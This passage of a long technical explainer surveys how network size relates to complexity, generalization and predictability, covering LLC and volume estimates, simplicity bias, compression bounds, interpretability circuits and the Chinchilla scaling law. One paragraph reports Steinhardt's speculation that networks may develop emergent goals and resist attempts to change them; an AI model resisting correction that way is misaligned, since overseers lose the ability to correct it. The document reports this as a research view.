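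One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) tried 25 combinations of settings to find one that works, then used 4,400 sampling steps for every LLC reading. It proposes replacing the LLC with a measure that needs less compute.

A more basic difficulty is that the sampler may move too far from the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings move each weight of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its typical size. This changes the model's predictions, so the result no longer describes the trained network. They instead changed one component at a time and kept only samples that preserved the model's predictions on the task of closing nested brackets correctly.

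Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and for a quadratic loss the LLC estimate is half the effective dimension. For the network in the earlier table, the estimate would be about 1.7 at z = 1. So in practice, the careful version of the estimate again depends on the cut-off that the theory had removed.

The count also depends on the cut-off z in a real language model. Ji and colleagues found no gap between a few large eigenvalues and a remainder close to zero. Maddox and colleagues had assumed such a gap, which would make the count about the same for any sensible z. Over the last hundredfold reduction in z that Ji and colleagues tested, the count grew roughly as z^−0.6, or about sixteenfold, so there was no single number of parameters in use for this model and task.

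Ji and colleagues also compared LLC estimates for the model's 144 components with the damage from removing each one. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.64 on their artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Drawing a trained network at random

The volume itself can also serve as a measure. Before training, a program draws the starting weights from a fixed probability distribution, and that draw has some probability of producing a network that behaves like the trained one. A function that many settings of the weights produce has a higher probability than one that requires precise settings.

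*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that the probability of randomly sampling a network equivalent to the trained Pythia model with 31 million parameters is 1 in 10^360,000,000. A network counted as equivalent if its predictions differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 on average, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

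That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits usually used to store each one. The figure therefore can't be how much the network has learned. Training may have moved some weights to values that were very unlikely under the starting distribution, and the estimate may also be too low.

Scherlis and Belrose explain why underestimates are so common. An earlier method, from Huang and colleagues in 2020, picks random directions from the trained weights and measures how far one can go in each before the network's behaviour changes too much. If that distance is r and there are N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. With N = 31 million, a direction that reaches 1% further than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. The directions that dominate the average are so rare that a sample of ordinary size misses them. Scherlis and Belrose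 write that the resulting estimate is, with high probability, "millions of orders of magnitude too small".

Scherlis and Belrose's own method favours flatter directions, which it finds from records that a common training algorithm already keeps, and then corrects for having favoured them. The estimates rose, which is almost certainly an improvement, since this kind of estimate is very unlikely to be far too high. Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close the estimates are to the true values. The method needs only modest computation, since most of their results used 100 directions, each requiring only repeated runs of the network on a small set of inputs. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the probability if one rescales the starting distribution to match.

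To test what the volume predicts, they trained two image networks of 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the sabotaged network did worse on new images and had a smaller volume by the end of training. The two had the same parameter count, as did the networks trained on true and random labels. Volume was a useful guide only once both networks had fitted their data. For much of the training, the sabotaged network had the larger volume because the additional goal slowed its learning.

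The volume estimates also conflict with the LLC. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, or how much difference in behaviour they allowed, the volume of the 31-million-parameter model scaled as the tolerance to the power of about N/2, or 15.5 million, as if every parameter mattered. Urdshals and colleagues' LLC estimates for the same model were in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the gap comes from their stricter definition of equivalent behaviour or from the starting distribution, which limits how much the flat directions can add. Their sampling method could also produce the gap. A random direction nearly always includes some movement along a steep one, so the distance r shrinks with the square root of the tolerance, and r^N then gives an exponent of N/2 even if most of the parameters do nothing.

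## How complex the learned function is

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. One can therefore measure the complexity of the function itself, by the length of its shortest description, instead of counting parameters or directions in parameter space.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every string.

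Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can therefore be shortened by more than 10 bits.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If a 10,000-bit program could, a few added lines would let it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. But the length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on that string's complexity, and in practice researchers use bounds from compression methods like those behind zip files.

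The number of weights in a network has little effect on the length of this kind of description. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that an architecture and a random seed fully specify an untrained network. Changing the width from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds three characters to the code but multiplies the number of weights by about a million. The training code, the data and the seed together specify a trained network, provided the computer repeats the arithmetic exactly. Describing the trained weights therefore never takes many more bits than describing these three things, however many weights there are. But the training data can be very long, so this bound alone doesn't show that the learned function is simple.

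### The bias towards simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for simplicity in functions with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of input values, so a string of 128 bits can list a function's outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Their network had 10 layers, with 40 neurons in each hidden layer and well over 10,000 parameters in total. It could represent all of these functions.

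The researchers first set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up much more often than others. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. The researchers measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the new patterns that appear as a program reads the 128 bits. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability.

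The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels this effect. There are about 1,000 times as many functions with K = 30 as with K = 20, but each is about 1,000 times less likely, so a random setting of the weights is about equally likely to produce a function of either complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling only as 2^−0.9K, the functions with K = 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those with K = 20.

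Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions without changing the network's size, by drawing the random weights from a distribution eight times as wide. Most draws then produced complex functions. They trained networks from both kinds of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Since 2^64 functions fit the training examples, a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on the new inputs when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

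In another experiment, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit past the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error but hardly changed the strongly biased network's error. Although the higher limit allowed many functions more complex than the target, that network rarely learned one.

The random draws also help predict what training will produce. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 1 in 850. Bayes' rule then gives

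probability of learning a function of complexity K ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

where P(K) is the share of random draws with that complexity and ε is the error of the best few functions at that complexity. The researchers calculated this product for several targets and compared it with the results of training 1,000 networks. It matched the main trends for both kinds of starting weights. But a forecaster would need to know the target function to calculate ε, and the result is a range of likely complexities, not an answer to any particular input.

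The results also closely matched calculations for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues conclude that size isn't an important factor in why large networks generalize at all, though width may affect how well they generalize.

It is hard to tell how far this applies to large models. On small sets of digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs, wider starting distributions again led to more errors, but those networks were too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which training introduces. According to a University of Oxford article about the work, the simplicity bias is too general to explain why some architectures outperform others. The article also says that networks do no better than guessing on average over all Boolean functions, so the bias helps only because real data tend to have simple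 patterns. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to networks with two-valued weights.

### Linear regions

For ReLU networks, one can instead count the pieces that make up the function. As long as no ReLU switches between off (an output of zero) and on, the whole network computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Each combination of on and off neurons is called an activation pattern, and the parts of the input space where the formula stays the same are called linear regions.

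Extra layers can multiply the number of regions. Two neurons can compute 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of the layer gives two peaks, and a third layer gives four. After 20 layers, with only 40 neurons in total, the function has 2^20 = 1,048,576 linear pieces.

Networks don't get near this maximum in practice. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that the average number of patterns at the start of training is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. With one input and 40 neurons, that is about 40 pieces instead of a million. The limit doesn't depend on depth. In the paper's experiments, the counts stayed close to this limit during training, even on memorization tasks that should have produced as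 many patterns as possible.

This limit is most informative for networks with few inputs. If Nielsen's digit network used ReLUs, its 100 hidden neurons could have at most 2^100 activation patterns. The limit of 100^784 is far larger, so it rules nothing out. A function with many regions can also have a short description. The function with a million pieces has a very short one, because it repeats the same layer 20 times.

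### Compression bounds

A short description is useful because it limits the error on new data. Suppose someone chooses a code for networks before seeing the training examples. At most 2^k networks can have a code of k bits. A bad network could fit the examples by luck, but with few candidates and many examples, it is unlikely that any of the bad ones will. With m independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

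test error − training error ≤ √((k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For k = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.06, so the test error is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error, regardless of the number of parameters. The code has to be fixed before training because otherwise one could assign a one-bit codeword to whatever network training produced.

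Unlike a bound based on VC dimension, this one can give different values for the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true and random labels. Anyone with the images and the second network can recover the random labels, so describing that network takes at least as many bits as the labels contain, about 166,000. That puts the right-hand side above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network that does no better than chance. The network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description. But to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, that description would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, which is less than one bit per 1,000 parameters.

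### Bounds for language models

The tokens in a document depend on one another, so m has to be the number of documents. According to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They credit Lotfi and colleagues with producing the first informative bounds for these models in 2024. Those bounds required compressing the models more than 100-fold, which made them perform much worse.

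Later the same year, Lotfi and colleagues bounded a narrower quantity, which is how much the average loss would change if each token of the training text were redrawn with the text before it unchanged. Every token then counts as a data point. Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound and applied it to compute-optimal models, whose size and amount of training text give the lowest loss for their training compute. By the estimate they use, these models train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

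If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits left after rounding each parameter, the description length per token is about

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

in nats, the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms. Finzi and colleagues work through an example with 3-bit parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for which they take C to be about 1/9.

| Term in the bound | Nats per token |
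|---|---|
| Description length times the loss of random guessing, C × ln 50,000 | 1.2 |
| Cost of limiting the loss on any one token, √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Increase in loss from rounding the parameters | 0.1 |
| Variation in loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The second term is necessary because a model's loss on a token grows without limit as the probability it gives that token approaches zero. Mixing a little random guessing into every prediction limits the loss. In this example, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound is at most 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative, but the actual gap is usually far smaller.

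Finzi and colleagues then evaluated the bound for Pythia models with 70 million parameters or more, rounding each parameter to 4 bits. Rounding failed for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they left it out. The bound improved with size. Its two largest terms stayed the same because they depend only on b and the ratio of parameters to tokens, so the two small terms account for the drop in the guaranteed gap. According to the fitted formula, the measure of variation between tokens falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion.

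Their argument that the largest term should also shrink uses the training run as a description. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token in a code based on the network's probabilities, and both train on that token. They repeat this for each token until the receiver has the whole text and the trained network. The message's length is the total loss during training. Subtracting the length of the text in a code based on the trained network gives an estimate of the information in the network. If four tokens take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits during training but 4 bits each afterwards, the estimate is 24 − 16 = 8 bits.

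For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of parameter count. The fitted formula gives about 19 billion bits for a model with a billion parameters, far more than the 4 billion bits needed to store its rounded weights. Ten times as many parameters would raise the estimate about threefold, so it should fall below the size of the rounded weights at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That crossover point is uncertain because it lies beyond the largest Pythia model and the fitted exponent is 0.5 ± 0.1. If the trend continues, larger compute-optimal models contain less information per parameter. The bound would still apply only to next-token prediction on the contexts in the training text, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more.

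### Contests between measures

A bound can be correct and still predict poorly which of two networks will do better on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared measures directly in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image networks and calculated 40 measures for them, varying seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each. All the networks trained to about the same low loss, so they could compare how much worse each one did on new images.

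They scored each measure by how closely its ranking of the networks matched the ranking by this gap. A score of 1 means that networks with a higher value always had a larger gap, and −1 means that they always had a smaller one.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth differs | Only width differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| Bound on VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
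| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.178 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.269 |

The spectral bound is based on how much each layer can stretch its input, and the path norm combines the weights along every path through the network. Sharpness is higher when a smaller change to the weights, relative to their size, spoils the fit to the training data. This version of sharpness was among the best measures, but with a score of 0.484 it still ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

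Networks with more parameters tended to have smaller generalization gaps, the opposite of what the classical view predicts. In pairs that differed only in depth, the network with more parameters had the smaller gap about 95% of the time. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) had reported a similar pattern. The model that performed best on new data in that study had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the training set.

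*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that average scores can hide consistent failures. The researchers ran 1.6 million ranking comparisons with 24 measures. In each case they changed one setting, such as depth from 2 to 3, trained networks with ten seeds at each value, and checked whether the measure predicted which value would give the larger gap. Every measure was wrong for all seeds in at least one case. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed in most of the cases where depth changed. Of 4,000 cases where only width changed, just 328 showed a difference larger than the noise, because the networks already had far more parameters than they needed.

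Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a single measure may not work in every case. If the examples far outnumber the parameters, the parameter count alone can explain a low error on new data. Otherwise, the error may be low because training found a boundary far from the nearest example. The size of the weights reflects that distance when they are set by a particular training method, but multiplying them all by 10 after training would change this measure without changing any classification.

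Later work hasn't settled which generalization measure works best. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) compares measures that apply to individual layers and provides a set of trained models for further tests. *Position* (2025) includes parameter count in a comparison across several image architectures and argues that many generalization measures are fragile.

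### Short descriptions and easy predictions

Even an exact value for a function's complexity wouldn't show how hard its outputs are to predict. A table of a million random answers has a very long description, but anyone who has the table can look up an answer in one step. A few dozen lines of code completely specify SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into 256 bits, but the only known way to predict even one bit of its output for a new file better than by guessing is to carry out the calculation.

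A short program can print a long list of SHA-256 outputs, but the Lempel-Ziv method that Mingard and colleagues used would rate the list as complex because it finds no repeated patterns there. The functions it rates as simple do have repeated patterns, which also make them easier to predict. The results of Mingard and colleagues are evidence of a bias towards this kind of simplicity, and don't show that every function with a short description is easy to learn or predict.

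The shortest known description of a large language model may be the least practical one for predicting its answers. Someone with only GPT-3's training code, data and seed would need to repeat the whole training run before computing a single answer. Computing the next token from the finished weights takes roughly 900 billion times fewer operations than that run.

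## Whether many interacting parts make a network hard to predict

Complexity in the sense of many interacting parts is more directly linked to unpredictability than capacity or description length is. Attempts to forecast or steer economies and ecosystems often go wrong, and some researchers expect the same when people try to forecast or steer large neural networks.

### Networks as complex adaptive systems

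The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made this argument in 2023. He defined a complex adaptive system as one with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and to one another over time. He counted deep networks as such systems, with the weights and layers as the components. In his examples, straightforward attempts at control backfire. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract more drivers and traffic gets worse. A park introduces a predator to reduce an invasive species, but the predator also eats native species.

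Steinhardt blamed two features for such failures. Feedback loops let a system resist a change or respond to it disproportionately. Emergence, as he used the word, means that nobody can trace a failure to one component, and that behaviour is hard to predict as the system evolves. He argued that ordinary engineering methods don't solve either problem. Engineers divide a system into independent modules, but the parts of an adaptive system adjust to each other until they are no longer independent. Engineers also add spare parts in case one fails, but redundancy makes networks harder to analyse. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, so removing one copy may have no visible effect.

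He considered the objection that neurons aren't agents, because they only do a little arithmetic and don't adapt to their circumstances as people, firms and animals do. He replied that groups of neurons might come to behave like agents, and compared them to compulsions in the human brain, which can resist attempts to get rid of them. He also pointed out that a network in use belongs to a larger system of users and other software. For example, if writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style may spread, and many people will have adapted to it by the time anyone tries to change it.

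The reply about groups of neurons was speculative. Steinhardt acknowledged in 2023 that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in deep networks, though he expected them to appear. The reply about users is more convincing, but it has little to do with size, because a small program that recommends videos to millions of people is part of the same kind of loop.

The philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner have proposed more exact criteria for a complex system. It must meet four conditions and also show at least one typical result, such as robustness to damage or stable structures that form without central direction. Some AI safety researchers argue that a network in training qualifies:

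- **Many elements and interactions.** GPT-3's feed-forward layers contain about 4.7 million neurons, while a beehive has around 100,000 bees.
- **Disorder, in the sense of decentralised control.** The change to each weight depends on only two signals, the output of the neuron before it and an error signal from the neuron after it.
- **Feedback.** Each change to a weight affects the signals that determine later changes.
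- **Openness.** Training examples and error signals keep arriving from outside.

A network also keeps working after losing a few neurons, and its training usually settles into a stable state. But only one of the four conditions, the number of elements, depends on size. Nielsen's digit network, with 79,510 parameters, met the other three during training. The feedback in this argument comes from changing weights, so it ends when training does. A language model generating text has a different kind of feedback, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

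A system can meet the criteria and still be predictable in some respects. A beehive meets them, yet its temperature is fairly steady. When the hive gets too hot, each bee responds to the heat it feels, and together their responses cool the hive.

### A gas, a one-variable map and Rule 110

A large number of parts does not by itself make a system hard to predict. In a gas, which is much simpler than a neural network, it makes the pressure easier to predict. A third of a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules. Nobody can follow them individually, but the pressure on the walls is the combined effect of their impacts. Random variations in a sum of N independent contributions are about 1/√N of the total, which is one part in 10 for 100 molecules and one part in 10¹¹ for 10²².

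This works only if the contributions are nearly independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

relative variation ≈ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.01, the variation is about 14% for 100 parts and 10% for 10²² parts. Adding more parts cannot reduce it below 10%, because the parts tend to deviate in the same direction.

A system with a single variable can be much harder to forecast than a gas. Start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

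x → 4x(1 − x)

If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles θ and any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 10⁻⁷ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁴ after 20 and 0.86 after 33, by which time the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten billion times more accurately would add only another 33 steps. However, the long-run average of x is one half from almost any starting value, so a forecaster can still predict the average of a million values without being able to predict the 50th.

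Feedback can also shrink errors. The rule x → (x + ½)/2 feeds its output back in and halves the error each time, so an error of 1 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁰ after 33 steps. The layers of a network can likewise amplify or shrink a change in the input. Suppose 50 ReLU neurons form a chain, each with one weight and no bias, for a total of 50 parameters. The chain multiplies a small change in a positive input by about 640 million if every weight is 1.5, but by about 0.005 if every weight is 0.9.

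Rule 110 is hard to predict for another reason. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all update at once. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
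| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 110, a single 1 in a row of zeros grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Matthew Cook proved that the rule is computationally universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No method can therefore determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Rule 110 is hard to predict because no general shortcut replaces running it, not because small errors grow, since every cell is exactly 0 or 1. Another eight-bit rule turns every cell to 0 whatever its neighbours are, so its behaviour is easy to predict.

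Predictability therefore depends on whether the quantity of interest is an average over nearly independent parts, whether feedback amplifies or damps small differences, and whether the answer can be found faster than by running the system. Like the pressure, a language model's pretraining loss is an average, in its case over a great many tokens. A particular answer from the model may be more like the 50th value of x, if small differences grow as the model produces it, or like a cell in Rule 110, if the only way to get the result is to run the model.

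### When more parts allow a simpler description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses "emergence" in a sense almost opposite to Steinhardt's. In the paper's sense, a system has emergent properties only if a coarser description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses a few bulk properties to predict how water flows and ignores individual molecules. Adding components can make such a description possible. This sense also differs from the common use of "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.

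But Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems of simple, nearly identical parts, such as fluids, from systems that absorb structure from a complicated environment, such as brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts every part of a network individually, so there is less reason to expect a simple law for the whole. They think such a law is still possible, but that researchers would have to find coarser variables inside the network and show that its behaviour depends on them.

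A transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello might be predictable despite its many interacting parts, because it formed an internal representation of the board. If its output depended only on that representation, someone could predict its moves from the state of the 64 squares without knowing the weights. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete. Another study concluded that the representation was a large collection of rules of thumb and that there was only weak evidence that it caused the network's predictions.

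### Whether a person could grasp the description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a short description exists for the most capable networks. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand that code, but nobody can explain how the millions of weights it produces distinguish cats from dogs.

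Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Books of advice help, but however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect a broadly capable system to be harder to compress than a Go program, because much of what it has to know is particular facts that no one could work out from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

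They require a description that a person can grasp, which is stricter than requiring low Kolmogorov complexity. They report that researchers could not easily compress networks for ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They also reject the comparison with a gas, because atoms are interchangeable and retain traces of their past only briefly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. The weights of a trained network aren't interchangeable either.

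If Lillicrap and Kording are right, the main obstacle is the variety of the world, not the parameter count. A linear network with 11 million weights that reduces to ten coefficients has a short description despite its size. Size still matters indirectly, since larger language models can store more facts. But many predictions don't require a complete description. They accept that a simplified model of eye movements could help predict them, and someone can predict that a language model will name Paris as the capital of France without knowing what it has stored about balloons.

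### Circuits in sparse networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings. They look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

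Some of the clearest circuits so far come from networks that OpenAI designed to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.

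To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many components as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same pretraining loss. The one for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections. When the researchers froze only the components in the circuits, performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

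Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. So researchers who understand a circuit can use it to predict a model's answers to untested inputs.

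The effect of size depends on whether one counts all the weights or only the nonzero ones. When Gao and colleagues made their sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable (its pretraining loss fell) and easier to explain (its circuits got smaller), probably because each neuron had fewer connections. But they found it hard to keep circuits this clear with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect sparse models to match the most capable systems. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, the worry Lillicrap and Kording raised.

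*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, and that this isn't true of dense models. The dense models it examined included a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so even a small network can evidently be hard to interpret.

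### Attribution graphs in dense models

Dense models are harder to interpret partly because they seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to get around it. The method trains a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from millions of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or an arithmetic pattern. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output.

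They used the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. For instance, when Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features combine the final digits 6 and 9 and favour answers ending in 5, while others narrow down the approximate size of the sum. Together, these features lead to the answer 95.

| Largest substitute for each model | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
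|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised error in reproducing the layers' outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With the substitute in place, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These were moderately difficult prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The graphs for individual prompts match the original output exactly, but only because the researchers add back whatever the features miss as unexplained error terms. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction depends on which prompts they chose, and even a successful graph leaves out part of the computation, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they can explain.

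The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one token to another. In one test, Haiku had to choose from three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that responds to option B, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

The larger error for Haiku fits the view that bigger models are harder to explain, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. The error fell for both models as the researchers added features. Simplifying a graph is still laborious. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain after the program removes the least important parts.

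### Whether circuits get harder to find as models grow

There are good reasons to expect many interacting parts to make a network hard to predict. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), in models with 70 billion parameters or more, components can combine in more ways across layers, each output may depend on more components, and superposition may be more severe, though this last point is still a hypothesis. The amount of computation is also a problem because many methods test each possible connection with a separate intervention, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If any two of 10 million features could be connected, there would be about 50 trillion pairs to test. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open library for finding circuits of connected features and tests it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

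Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared circuits in six models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each layer's attention part has several heads that work in parallel. In Pythia every head has its own weights, while in Qwen2.5 groups of six or seven heads share some of theirs. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage on three tasks. The tasks were to recall simple facts, to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other.

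| Model | Parameters | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The fact column uses only facts that every model in the same family knew. The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the repeated-sequence task at all, so its figure for that task doesn't measure a circuit. Venkatesh also gives a figure of eight heads for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which contradicts the table's figure.

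The two families differ from each other much more than the models within each family do. The number of heads rises somewhat with model size for repeated sequences, but shows no steady trend for names or facts. This is evidence against a simple rule that larger models have more diffuse circuits, at least up to 7 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that the design of the attention heads explains the difference between the families, because their training data and methods also differed. Disabling weights that several heads share can affect all of those heads at once, so the counts may not be fully comparable. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Disabling it may damage something that many tasks rely on, and if so, finding it explains little about how the model recalls a particular fact.

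## How well size predicts training loss

Researchers have forecast the pretraining loss of large models from much smaller ones, in some cases to within 1%, without having to trace the networks' circuits. In several respects, larger networks also behave more regularly than small ones, contrary to the argument that a network's size makes it unpredictable.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law for loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained over 400 language models with up to about 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

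L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't always know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of having limited text.

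Their published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that kind the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Halving the parameters, a cut of 35 billion, while keeping the same text raises the second term to 0.106 and the loss by about 0.02, to 1.96. The model then typically gives the right token about 2% less probability.

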